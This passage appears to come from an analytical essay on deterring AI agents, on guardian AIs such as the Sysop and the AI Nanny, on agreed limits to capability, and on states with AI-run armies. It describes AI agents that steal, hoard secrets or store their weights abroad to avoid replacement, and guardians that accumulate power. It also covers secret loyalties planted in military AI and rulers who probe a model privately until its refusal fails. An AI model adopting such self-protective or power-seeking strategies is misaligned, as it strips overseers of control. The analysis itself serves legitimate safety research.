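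| Has ten hidden copies, each with a 50% chance of discovery | 0.02 | None is high enough |

A harsher penalty can't fix the last row, because deletion is already the harshest penalty for an agent that cares only about its goal. (An agent that cared about this particular copy of itself would be easier to deter.) This limit on punishment also encourages large crimes. An agent that robs eleven victims at once gains 110 units, more than its existence is worth to it, so it would go ahead even if it were certain to be caught.

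An agent stands to lose ten times as much from the same threat in the second row as in the third. Giving agents some assurance that their owners won't delete them arbitrarily would therefore make the punishment for robbery more effective. Hernandez Delgado discusses another way to give an AI something to lose, from a draft proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil. Trusted humans would sign enforceable contracts on the AI's behalf and pass on the benefits if it behaved lawfully. The AI couldn't sue if they kept the benefits, so it would have to trust them.

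Penalties on owners avoid part of the problem, since an owner has money and expects to be around next year. An agent loyal to its owner will hold back from a crime that would expose the owner to heavy damages. But these penalties again require attribution, and they don't deter an agent that has escaped its owner or doesn't care what happens to him.

Recovering stolen property quickly deters an agent with nothing to lose more effectively than punishment does. Suppose a thief uses 1 unit of resources to steal 10. If the enforcer returns the stolen units in more than 90% of cases, the thief loses resources on average, whether or not it expects to be punished. After 81 days, the thief would probably have already used the stolen computing time.

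Designing AI agents to follow the law could restrain some of those that penalties can't. If four in five potential attackers refuse to break the law and penalties deter three quarters of the rest, the two together stop 95% of attacks. At that level, the agent in the first chapter's example had no reason to arm itself. The figure would not hold if most of the agents ran on one model and shared its defects.

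## A single AI system built to guard everyone

Courts, penalties and fear of precedent all fail to deter some attackers. A *guardian system* is an AI system built to stop other agents, human or artificial, from attacking one another, and it is supposed to deter every attacker. The main designs differ in how much the guardian would interfere and how long it would stay in place, but in all of them it is stronger than everyone it guards.

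### The Sysop

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, expected a self-improving AI to become far more capable than humanity, perhaps very quickly. If its builders made it benevolent, he thought, it would probably become a single "operating system" for the Solar System. He called this the *Sysop Scenario*, after the system operator who runs a shared computer. Everyone alive at the time could stay on Earth, or move their minds onto computers and receive a six-billionth share of the Solar System. People could do almost anything with the matter they owned, but an attempt to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbor's house would fail, much as an illegal operation fails on a computer.

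Yudkowsky argues for a single guardian by considering a world with many superintelligences, each running its own community. If people keep creating new ones, he argues, sooner or later one will be an aggressor that devours everyone who isn't behind strong enough walls. He compares this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If each new superintelligence has a 1% chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one is 63% after a hundred of them and over 99% after five hundred. Perfect walls would create a different problem, because a ruler could torture the inhabitants of his own community and nobody could get in to stop him.

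A satiable agent would be content with perfect walls, since it could protect the little it needs and ignore everyone else. But a Sysop that aims to prevent torture can't let anyone have them, because it has to be able to see and act inside every community, including that of an agent that has never threatened anybody.

The scenario includes more generous terms for property. Yudkowsky saw that minds able to copy themselves might divide a fixed supply of resources into shares too small to be useful. He suggested that anyone who creates a new mind should have to give it a minimum amount of matter, energy and computing power, perhaps enough to run at full speed until the end of the universe. That much would very likely satisfy a satiable AI agent.

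Yudkowsky predicted that a benevolent AI would choose the Sysop, but he thought better evidence could overturn this prediction and didn't want programmers to build the Sysop in as a goal. He later moved away from the idea, proposing in 2004 that the first superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. By 2025, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares were calling for an international ban on building superintelligence.

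*The Sysop and the Cassandra* recounts a blogger's memory of hearing Yudkowsky present the Sysop to five people around 2001. The blogger thinks the Sysop plan and the later ban are both mistaken because they are absolutist. Both also rest on the premise that one hostile superintelligence could ruin everyone. Yudkowsky seems to have kept that premise but lost confidence that anyone could build a friendly superintelligence first.

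### A nanny for two hundred years

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought that a reliably benevolent superintelligence was well beyond the science of the time. His *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) proposed, as a stopgap, a system about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance, control a large force of robots, and be connected to robot factories, buildings and self-driving cars.

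Goertzel lists the goals that builders would give the AI Nanny. It would have strong inhibitions against changing those goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would work to end disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of basic goods. It would prevent the development of technologies that threatened its ability to carry out its other goals, and it would listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misread its instructions. It would have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

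He argues that technology lets small groups do more damage with less money and skill, while humans become less able to keep watch. He doesn't think anyone can stop technological progress, and he doesn't want to stop it for good. He compares the Nanny to government and considers both odious and necessary. He is candid about the risk, answering only "Oops" to the objection that somebody might notice a fatal flaw just after the launch, when it would be too late to undo.

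Critics had asked whether Omohundro's argument about AI drives implies that the Nanny would gather resources and power. Goertzel replies that the argument applies to systems competing with rivals of roughly equal strength. The Nanny would have no such rivals, because one of its goals would be to stay smarter and more powerful than any human for 200 years. But an agent with that goal has a reason to gather more resources and power whenever others catch up. Goertzel's design therefore includes defensive accumulation, and it avoids the consequences only if the Nanny can keep everyone else from growing stronger.

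In the journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), Goertzel also considers a guardian that permanently prevents the singularity, the point at which AI improves far beyond human understanding. He later put much of his effort into SingularityNET, a decentralized network of AI services, which is nearly the opposite of one system controlling the world.

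### A gatekeeper and a hidden protector

The physicist Max Tegmark describes two less intrusive guardians in *Life 3.0* (2017). His *gatekeeper* is a superintelligence whose only goal is to prevent anyone from creating another superintelligence, with as little interference as possible. It would start by spreading the idea that people should avoid building one. If some researchers went ahead, it would try to discourage them, then distract them, and would sabotage their work only if nothing else succeeded. Humans could otherwise live as they pleased, though they could never have some technologies.

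The *protector god* looks after human happiness but hides so well that many people doubt it exists. It intervenes only in ways that leave humans feeling in charge of their lives, so it must allow some preventable suffering.

Tegmark offers these as scenarios to debate and recommends neither. The Future of Life Institute, which he leads, has since called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

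The gatekeeper gives a satiable agent only narrow protection. It stops new superintelligences, which might be the worst attackers, but it has no reason to stop an ordinary thief from raiding the agent's servers. The protector god might stop the thief, but an agent that doesn't know about its protector has no reason to disarm or to stop accumulating resources.

### Why a guarantee keeps the guardian growing

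In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be an AI, a dictatorship, a democratic world government, or a set of global norms with effective means of enforcement.

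A guardian that guarantees everyone's safety has to be a singleton, stronger than every possible attacker or coalition of attackers. If some group could overthrow it, that group could then attack anyone it liked, so the guarantee would be false.

Let G be the guardian's strength and S the combined strength of everyone else. Under the contest formula from the example of an agent that needs 10 units, the guardian defeats a coalition of all the others with probability G/(G + S). To win with probability c, it needs:

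G = S × c/(1 − c)

For a 99% chance of success, G has to be 99 times S, so whenever S doubles, G has to double too. S has to include everyone, because the guardian can't know in advance who will join an attack. Next year's S will include systems that nobody has built yet, so the guardian has to watch laboratories and data centers as well as armies.

| Times the clients' combined strength has doubled | Clients' combined strength | Guardian's strength needed for a 99% chance | Chance of a guardian that stays at 9,900 |
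|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9,900 | 99% |
| 1 | 200 | 19,800 | 98% |
| 5 | 3,200 | 316,800 | 76% |
| 10 | 102,400 | about 10 million | 9% |
| 20 | about 105 million | about 10 billion | 0.01% |

The guardian spares its clients an arms race by accumulating defensive resources in their place. A hundred agents with 1 unit each can't all make themselves 99% safe, because each would need 99 times as much as its attacker. Under a guardian they can all stay at 1 unit, but the guardian holds 99 units for every unit of theirs and has to maintain that ratio however much they grow.

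Surveillance can replace some of this strength. Suppose a plot starts with 1 of the clients' 100 units and, unless the guardian catches it early, grows until it includes everyone. A guardian that catches 90% of plots early needs only about 1,000 units to be 99% safe, and one that catches 99% needs about 160. This large reduction in required strength explains why every design on this list involves watching people. But the guardian must still grow with its clients, since all of these amounts double when the clients' strength does.

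The same figures show how helpless the clients are. If the guardian has a 99% chance of defeating all of them together, they have a 1% chance of defeating it if it turns on them, and no improvement in the guarantee can make them less helpless.

The multiple depends on the formula. If an advantage in numbers counts for more, as in Myerson's example of the ruler and his captains, the guardian needs about 21 times its clients' strength instead of 99 times. Its strength still has to double when theirs does. This pressure to grow would disappear only if defensive technology improved as fast as attackers gained strength, which is roughly the case Yudkowsky's perfect walls represent.

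Even with a 99% chance of winning each fight, a guardian that faced one all-out attack a year would have only a 13% chance of surviving Goertzel's 200 years. It would need about 19,900 times its clients' strength to raise that chance to 99%. Most agents wouldn't attack at such odds, but an agent that expects to be deleted anyway has little to lose by trying.

The guardian also can't count on its clients' strength growing steadily. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models. The figures measure how badly each model predicts code it hasn't seen, so lower is better. They fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and have fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. This shows how suddenly a trend can change, though it doesn't measure fighting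 strength. If a guardian expects its clients' strength to double once in a year and it doubles seven times, the guardian's chance of success drops from 99% to 61% within that year.

The guardian's growth also puts its clients at risk. In Yudkowsky's card analogy, building one guardian instead of many AIs means drawing one card instead of many, but each major redesign of the guardian draws another. If each doubling in its growth has a 1% chance of corrupting its goals, the chance that they have been corrupted reaches about 18% after twenty doublings.

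Yudkowsky saw no good reason why a benevolent AI should not race to the "greatest obtainable degree of material power". He argued that the tendency to abuse power evolved in humans and that other minds need not share it. He may be right, but the clients' worry doesn't depend on corruption. Even a guardian with perfect intentions would have to keep 99% of all the strength in the world to meet its guarantee, and nobody could then correct a mistake in its goals by force.

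### A guardian that wants little

An obvious remedy is to build a satiable guardian, which would not demand excessive tribute. Like a moderate version of Grossman's king, a guardian that wanted nothing beyond its task and disliked waste would have no reason to collect more than protection requires.

Protection requires a lot of strength because a guardian must stay ahead of others, and no fixed amount is enough while the others are growing. Its builders could tell it to settle for less certainty. A 90% chance of success takes 9 times the clients' strength instead of 99 times, which leaves far more for everyone else, but the amount still doubles when the clients' strength doubles. The builders could also give the guardian a fixed budget, and the last column of the table shows what would then happen to the clients.

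Someone also has to check that the guardian is satiable before it becomes too strong to correct. According to *Nanny AI*, a wiki entry on Goertzel's proposal, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that building a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of building a benevolent superintelligence. If so, the Nanny would be about as hard to build as the superintelligence it is meant to buy time for.

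Goertzel disagrees because he thinks the hardest problem is keeping an AI's goals stable while it radically redesigns itself, and the AI Nanny isn't supposed to redesign itself that way. This is a good answer if the guardian can stay roughly as it is, but it can't do so if its clients keep doubling their strength.

### Stopping everyone else from growing

If S stays at 100, a guardian with 9,900 units never needs more. Goertzel's Nanny and Tegmark's gatekeeper rely on S staying fixed, since both prevent others from developing rival systems. A satiable client gives up little by accepting a cap on its own strength, while an expansionist gives up nearly everything it wants. The cap therefore mostly restricts the agents that satiable clients have reason to fear.

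A ban on building smarter AI only works if the guardian catches nearly everyone who breaks it. A hidden project that starts with 1 unit and doubles every month would pass 9,900 units in its fourteenth month. Goertzel is confident that his proposed guardian, the AI Nanny, would notice, and compares it to an intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. But chimps can't build anything smarter than their supervisor, while the Nanny has to stop humans from building something smarter than it.

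A cap also needs something to measure. Yudkowsky described a simple brake, *controlled ascent*, for a single self-improving program. A counter would record each improvement the program made to itself. If the program normally made 1,000 a day, it would stop improving itself after 50,000 that its programmers hadn't approved, and shut down at 51,000. He pointed out that the counter would miss a program that made a few very large improvements. He also thought an advanced AI would respect such a brake only if it agreed with the reasons for it, and that a permanent delay was "probably impossible to justify" to any well-designed AI.

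In a world of many AI agents, a lasting cap needs either the continued agreement of all the capable ones or an enforcer that can overpower those that disagree. Under Goertzel's plan, the Nanny is that enforcer. Only its own inhibition against rapid change holds the Nanny itself to the cap, and the Nanny would have a strong reason to set that inhibition aside if it discovered a rival.

### Leaving on time

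Goertzel's 200-year limit is meant to keep an emergency measure from becoming a permanent government. It would also limit the time in which something could go wrong. But the Nanny has to hand over control to a more intelligent AI, the kind of system it will have spent 200 years preventing. It would have to build that successor or supervise the people who did. Goertzel's list sets a deadline for the handover but doesn't include a test of the successor's goals. He suggests that if nobody knows how to make a safe successor by then, people could launch the Nanny again, perhaps with a better condition for giving up control.

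No client could force the Nanny to step down by its deadline, so whether it does depends on its own goals. A second system could remove the Nanny only if it were stronger, and the clients would then need some way to be sure that the second system stepped down too.

A reliable end date also has a drawback. Clients have a reason to arm themselves before that date, and the guardian has a reason to prevent them while it is on duty. If the guardian succeeds, a weak satiable agent will be unarmed when the protection ends.

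### Several guardians

People usually protect themselves from a ruler who might turn on his subjects by dividing his powers, and an AI guardian's powers could be divided too. Suppose there are three guardians of equal strength, two of them must agree before any of them uses force, and each has a 10% chance of going bad. If the chances are independent, two or more go bad 2.8% of the time. If the three are copies of one model with the same defect, they go bad together, and the chance is 10%, the same as for a single guardian.

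Voting doesn't restrain a guardian that ignores the vote. Under the same contest formula, two loyal guardians have a two in three chance of beating one rogue of equal strength, even if the clients stay out of the fight. Nine loyal guardians have a 90% chance against one rogue. Raising that to 99% takes 99 loyal guardians, but if each of the hundred has a 10% chance of going rogue, about ten can be expected to. If those ten join forces, the loyal guardians' chance of winning falls back to 90%.

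The arrangement depends on the other guardians to act as the enforcer, much like the captains in Myerson's court. Something must also keep them from fighting over clients, as Konrad and Skaperdas's lords do, and from merging or losing their business to whichever of them wins most often, as Nozick expected of protection firms. If they built an AI together to police the agreement, it would have to be stronger than all of them, which would make it a single guardian again.

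Division is still the most useful of these remedies for a client, because it is the only one that leaves anyone able to resist a guardian that goes wrong. It lowers the chance of betrayal but gives up the guarantee. A client that would accept 90% safety might well prefer division.

### Agreed limits instead of a guardian

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, proposed a cap on AI growth that involves no guardian. They want to avoid the outcome that Goertzel was willing to risk. Earlier that month, Altman said he and Brockman agreed that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea", according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

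OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that keeping people in control is a reason both to build AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes Altman and Brockman's warning that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is far beyond human understanding. This concern would rule out the Sysop even if Yudkowsky's builders had succeeded in every respect.

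*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman propose that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people themselves become more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman think the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

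Under this plan, developers have to wait until the people watching them have caught up, whereas in the guardian designs the guardian has to keep up with whatever its clients become. As long as the limits hold, existing governments and courts might remain strong enough to enforce the law without anyone having to build a stronger enforcer. A weak satiable AI would be somewhat safer, because the limits would also apply to the strongest AI that might rob it, but it would still need some other protection from attackers below the limit.

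Altman and Brockman suggest using *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text, as a measure. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for it a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, so progress at prediction is the best guide to overall progress.

The measure has a gap much like the one in Yudkowsky's counter. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the proposal on behalf of Anthropic but notes that the score doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same score for prediction but scored 127 and 149 for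 general capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Developers who had reached the limit would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, and could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that, with perplexity held constant, the capability of open-weight reasoning models rose about half as fast as that of the best such models (the range is 35% to 75%). A cap on perplexity might therefore at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' models, especially if a cap left only other kinds of improvement available.

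Halving the speed would give the guardian more time, but it would still have to grow. If strength followed Ivanov's ratio, the clients in the table would double their strength about five times in the period in which they would otherwise have doubled it ten times. A guardian that stayed at 9,900 units would then have a 73% chance against them instead of 9%.

Perplexity also describes a single model, and anyone with enough chips can run many copies of it. If every AI stayed at a strength of 1 but the number of copies grew from 100 to 102,400, their combined strength could follow the table exactly. This assumes that the copies' strengths add up, which is doubtful for tasks that need one very capable mind and more plausible for raids on thousands of servers. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) mentions limits on computing power and on the number of copies a system may run as other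 possible approaches. A cap meant to protect weak agents would need such limits too.

Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to a developer that exceeded it. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh for a first proposal, but without a penalty each developer faces a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and it wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

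Newton heard several speakers raise the idea of such limits at a conference in October, but concludes that the means to enforce them don't yet exist. No single company or country could do it, and the current US government actively opposes such restrictions. If somebody did enforce them effectively across the whole world, the result would amount to what Bostrom calls a singleton, though it would consist of rules and inspectors rather than a single AI system.

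Those inspectors would have an easier task than a guardian. They would need to watch the relatively few companies and governments that can train a leading model, which takes large buildings that use a lot of electricity. A government can already send police to a data center on its own territory, but not to one in another country, so governments would have to inspect each other, and each would need to believe that the others would stop too. A training method that needed far fewer chips would make even domestic inspection much harder, because the inspectors would no longer know which buildings to visit.

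## A state whose police and army are run by AI

Inspectors who watch data centers are people, and they may stop inspecting if the government mistreats them. Every ruler has likewise needed soldiers and police who obey, officials who cooperate and subjects who produce something to tax. AI could eventually do all three kinds of work, and an enforcer would then no longer need the people it governs.

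### What rulers need from people

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. An elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. But refusal often fails. In May 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors removed him, and other commanders carried out the order.

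A ruler needs enough people to obey him, not everyone. Suppose he needs 15 of his 20 army units to carry out an illegal order, and each human unit independently has a 50% chance of obeying. The table shows what happens as he replaces human units with machines that always obey.

| Machine units | Human units | Chance that at least 15 units obey |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 2% |
| 5 | 15 | 15% |
| 10 | 10 | 62% |
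| 15 | 5 | 100% |

Automating half the army removes most of the restraint that comes from soldiers being able to refuse orders. The effect could be even larger, because soldiers don't decide independently whether to obey. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) draws on research by the political scientist Naunihal Singh to argue that units are more likely to comply when they see signs that a coup has support. Ten machine units already in the streets would be such a sign.

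Taxpayers and officials restrain a ruler more slowly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve people's interests largely because they can't run without people. For example, it says the need for skilled workers gave states a reason to fund schools. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces. *Rentier states*, which live mainly on oil or other outside revenue, need their citizens less. They can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and citizens who pay no taxes take less part in politics.

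### What happens to each restraint

According to Kulveit and colleagues, soldiers can restrain a government by refusing particular orders. If it does too much harm to the population they come from, they can also overthrow it or stand aside while others do. AI police and soldiers wouldn't necessarily do any of this. A ruler who doesn't have to promise his forces anything also doesn't need a court like the one in Myerson's model, which could depose him for breaking his promises.

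Officials use their own judgment when they apply a law, and sometimes stall. An AI system could apply a new rule everywhere at once and, if the ruler controls it, would not build a power base of its own. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that AI might improve record keeping and reduce corruption, which could benefit citizens too. Whether AI strengthens institutions depends on whether it mostly helps humans oversee them or takes over the oversight.

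If AI does most of the work, tax revenue will come mainly from AI profits. A government could share these profits with citizens who have lost their wages, but Kulveit and colleagues note that citizens would then depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on them for its revenue. Citizens could still revolt as a last resort, but AI surveillance might let the police break up a protest before it grows.

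What restrains a ruler depends on whether the army or the economy is automated first. A ruler with an automated army and human taxpayers resembles Olson's stationary bandit: he no longer fears his subjects, but he still wants them to be productive. If the economy is automated first, the government no longer needs people's taxes, but human soldiers can still refuse to harm them. Either the need for taxpayers or the soldiers' ability to refuse could restrain the ruler for a while without the other.

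A ruler whose police and army are run by AI still isn't fully independent. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that AI makes a state more capable but leaves its ruler dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them. This dependence gives influence over him to a chip supplier or a cloud company, but not to the people he governs.

### How a small group could seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar study the most sudden version of this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organization Forethought. A coup today needs many accomplices, any of whom might refuse to help or reveal the plot. The report describes three ways that AI more capable than humans could make accomplices unnecessary.

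A head of state or a general could replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI project could also give their systems a secret loyalty, so that military robots pass every security test and later turn on the government that bought them. AI systems will help to build their successors, so such a loyalty could pass from one generation to the next. Finally, if only a few people can use the most capable systems, they could set huge numbers of copies to work on strategy, weapons and hacking until they were strong enough to take over.

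Once a state's forces are automated, a coup takes few further steps. Rivalry with other countries pushes an army to deploy autonomous systems before anyone has checked them thoroughly. Somebody then gains control of enough of them, through the chain of command or through loyalties hidden in the systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds cyberattack as a route, which is especially attractive because the attacker takes control of the army instead of merely disabling it. The captured forces don't have to defeat the whole military, since Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the fight. Once in power, a dictator could use automated police to put down any uprising.

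The three propose that developers train models to refuse to help with coups and audit models, training data and code for secret loyalties. They also say that security measures should apply even to a developer's own executives, and that several independent bodies should have access to the strongest systems. They want governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure that no one person directs enough of it to stage a coup.

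*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that dividing the forces helps only if no single coalition can block every way of restoring lawful control. Suppose a government can stop a rogue force by shutting down its data center, canceling its credentials or sending other troops. If one cloud company runs the data center, the credential system and the troops' communications, it can block all three, even if many firms built the robots.

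These safeguards are also less effective against a leader who already holds office lawfully and consolidates power. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* describes this as probably more plausible than a coup, because consolidation doesn't require a coalition of AI systems acting on their own.

### What governments have built by late 2026

No country yet has an army or police force like the ones in these forecasts, but the United States is automating its military quickly. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one headquarters. The target date for its first operational capability is October 1, 2027 (Vincent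 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

The new command needs authorization from Congress, but according to the memo that Vincent obtained, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if legislation doesn't pass. Because its headquarters will have a large human staff, the command is far from being one person's private army, but it does concentrate forces that Davidson and his co-authors would rather keep apart.

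AI already helps to choose military targets. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) cites several accounts that Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude to assess intelligence and identify targets during the American strikes on Iran in March 2026. Claude ran inside Maven, a platform made by Palantir. At a Washington hearing in September, critics warned that such targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

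DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes a plan to have AI help classify and declassify military documents. Whoever does this administrative work influences what Congress and the public can find out.

The existing rules on military and police AI have large gaps. A 2023 Pentagon directive called for weapons that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. One officer could satisfy that requirement, so it does little to preserve the number of people who could refuse an order. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writes that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. In October 2026, a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon AI projects don't always follow the department's own guidelines, according to Eisner (2026),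 in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. For police, the European Union's AI Act forbids using profiling alone to predict that someone will commit a crime, and it restricts live face recognition in public places. The Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes.

### Who would lose control

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control of the state without a coup or any plan to seize power. In their scenario, each government automates because AI is cheaper and because its rivals are automating. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to draft the laws, explain them and carry them out. In the milder outcome, public services are excellent but citizens have hardly any influence over them. In the worse one, the state pursues its own survival and treats people as a nuisance.

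Davidson agrees that a state which doesn't need its citizens' work has less reason to look after them. But in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that this would concentrate power in a small group of officials, executives and owners, and that Kulveit and colleagues give little reason to expect that group to lose control. Its members could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and would be few enough to coordinate. He guesses that a future in which developers solve the technical problem of alignment but everyone still loses power is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

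One answer is that formal authority can outlast real power. The British government still acts in the name of a king who decides almost nothing. But English kings lost their power through open conflict, not gradually and unnoticed. Parliament's supporters fought and beheaded one king, and a later one fled the country. This history suggests that powerful people notice when they are losing control and fight to keep it, which supports Davidson's side of the argument.

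The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that ordinary people notice as well. He argues that gradual scenarios include every feedback that makes matters worse and none that slows them down. Societies in these scenarios slide toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which he finds hard to reconcile with history. He is probably right that people will resist. But strikes, tax revolts and mutinies work because the state needs the people taking part, so resistance that starts after automation will have less leverage.

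The dispute over whether a few people or nobody controls the AI police and army matters less to anyone outside that small group. In either case, ordinary citizens and ordinary AI agents have nothing the state must bargain for.

### A state that needs AI labor

At first sight, AI agents gain the state protection that citizens lose. A state funded by taxes on AI work has a reason to protect the agents that do it, much as earlier states protected farmers.

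A state has less reason to respect an agent's property if the agent can be copied. Suppose a satiable agent holds 50 units of property and pays 5 a year in tax. If the state seizes the property and nobody can replace the agent, the lost taxes exceed the gain after ten years. If the state can replace the agent within a month with a copy that does the same work and starts with no property, it loses less than half a unit of tax. The state may therefore need AI labor more than ever without needing this particular agent.

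An agent could keep some influence by being hard to copy, for example by storing its weights abroad or refusing to share some valuable knowledge. Even an agent with no use for more hardware would then have a reason to hoard secrets, which is also defensive accumulation. A state that noticed the hoarding might well treat it as a threat.

Copying would also keep AI wages low. Davidson suggests they may fall to subsistence level, because companies can quickly make more computing power and run more AI workers on it. An agent paid just enough to keep running could never save the modest amount its goal requires, and a satiable agent that poor may be hard to deter from crime.

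Measures to protect humans could make the agent's position worse. Kulveit and colleagues suggest limiting AI ownership of assets, taxing AI revenue progressively and keeping humans involved in important decisions. These measures might keep the state dependent on people, but limits on ownership would take away the property rights that Salib and Goldstein see as the basis for peace between humans and AIs.

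The AI soldiers might be the exception. If they had their own goals and couldn't be retrained, the ruler would have to keep his promises to them, as the ruler in Myerson's model must with his captains. He still wouldn't necessarily have to keep his promises to a satiable agent outside the army. If the state can rewrite its soldiers' goals, it doesn't have to keep its promises to them either.

Greed, competition with rivals and the disarming of clients can each turn an ordinary enforcer into an expanding power. An enforcer can also become one when it stops depending on the people it governs, even if what it wants stays the same. Robbing its subjects used to reduce its tax revenue and its soldiers' loyalty. Once robbery has neither effect, even a slight use for their property is reason enough to take it. Its subjects might still not arm themselves, because resistance would be futile.

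### Soldiers that refuse

AI soldiers could in principle be better than human ones at refusing illegal orders. A ruler can't threaten their families or win them over with promotions, and they don't follow a crowd out of fear. They could check an order against the law in a moment, and their builders could test them on thousands of illegal orders before deployment. Building them to refuse such orders would apply the idea of law-following AI where it matters most. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend this as part of their defense against coups.

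The trouble is that copies of one model tend to fail together. In the example of the 20 army units, human soldiers who each obeyed half the time gave the ruler a 2% chance. If one model runs all 20 units and refuses 95% of illegal orders, he has a 5% chance, so the far more scrupulous machines restrain him less. (The comparison flatters the humans, who also influence each other.)

The ruler may also get more than one try. A general who sounds out human officers about a coup risks arrest after the first conversation, but a ruler with a private copy of the model could test different wordings and false cover stories in secret. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of working, twenty attempts give him a 64% chance of finding at least one that works.

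Buying from several suppliers helps only if he can't practice like this. Suppose three independent models each control a third of the army and he needs two of them. His chance of success is 0.7% with one attempt on each model and 71% with twenty private attempts on each. In this example, control over who can run copies of the soldiers matters more than the number of suppliers.

Refusal also works only if the people who buy and train the AI soldiers don't remove it. Anthropic tested part of this when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In March 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. A judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August as unlawful retaliation, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In September,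 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, argued in late November that the full appeals court would probably rehear the case.

Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, points out that even the August ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. A government with that freedom can presumably also replace an AI soldier that refuses orders, though it may take some time. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* reports that Claude went on processing targets after the government had banned it, because it was too deeply built into classified systems to remove. The same work notes that the constitution Anthropic wrote to guide Claude's conduct covers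 its general-access models but not military deployments. The rules that developers write for publicly available AI may therefore not apply to the AI an army uses.

The appeals court's majority worried about a different problem, the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down in the middle of an operation. That worry has some merit even if the government has no bad intentions. Suppose one order in 10,000 is illegal, and an AI soldier refuses 95% of illegal orders but also 0.1% of lawful ones. Out of 10,000 orders, it would wrongly refuse about ten and rightly refuse about one. Commanders would see that about 91% of refusals were mistakes and would want an override, which a ruler planning a coup could also use.

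*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) discusses whether military AI could ever allow for the kind of disobedience that humans have shown. It suggests that countries might benefit from insisting that their adversaries keep humans in control, since machines without compassion could be more dangerous than enemy soldiers. A treaty requiring human control would keep rulers partly dependent on human soldiers, because a ruler can't retrain a conscript overnight. Each government would have to accept a slower army in return for its rivals doing the same.

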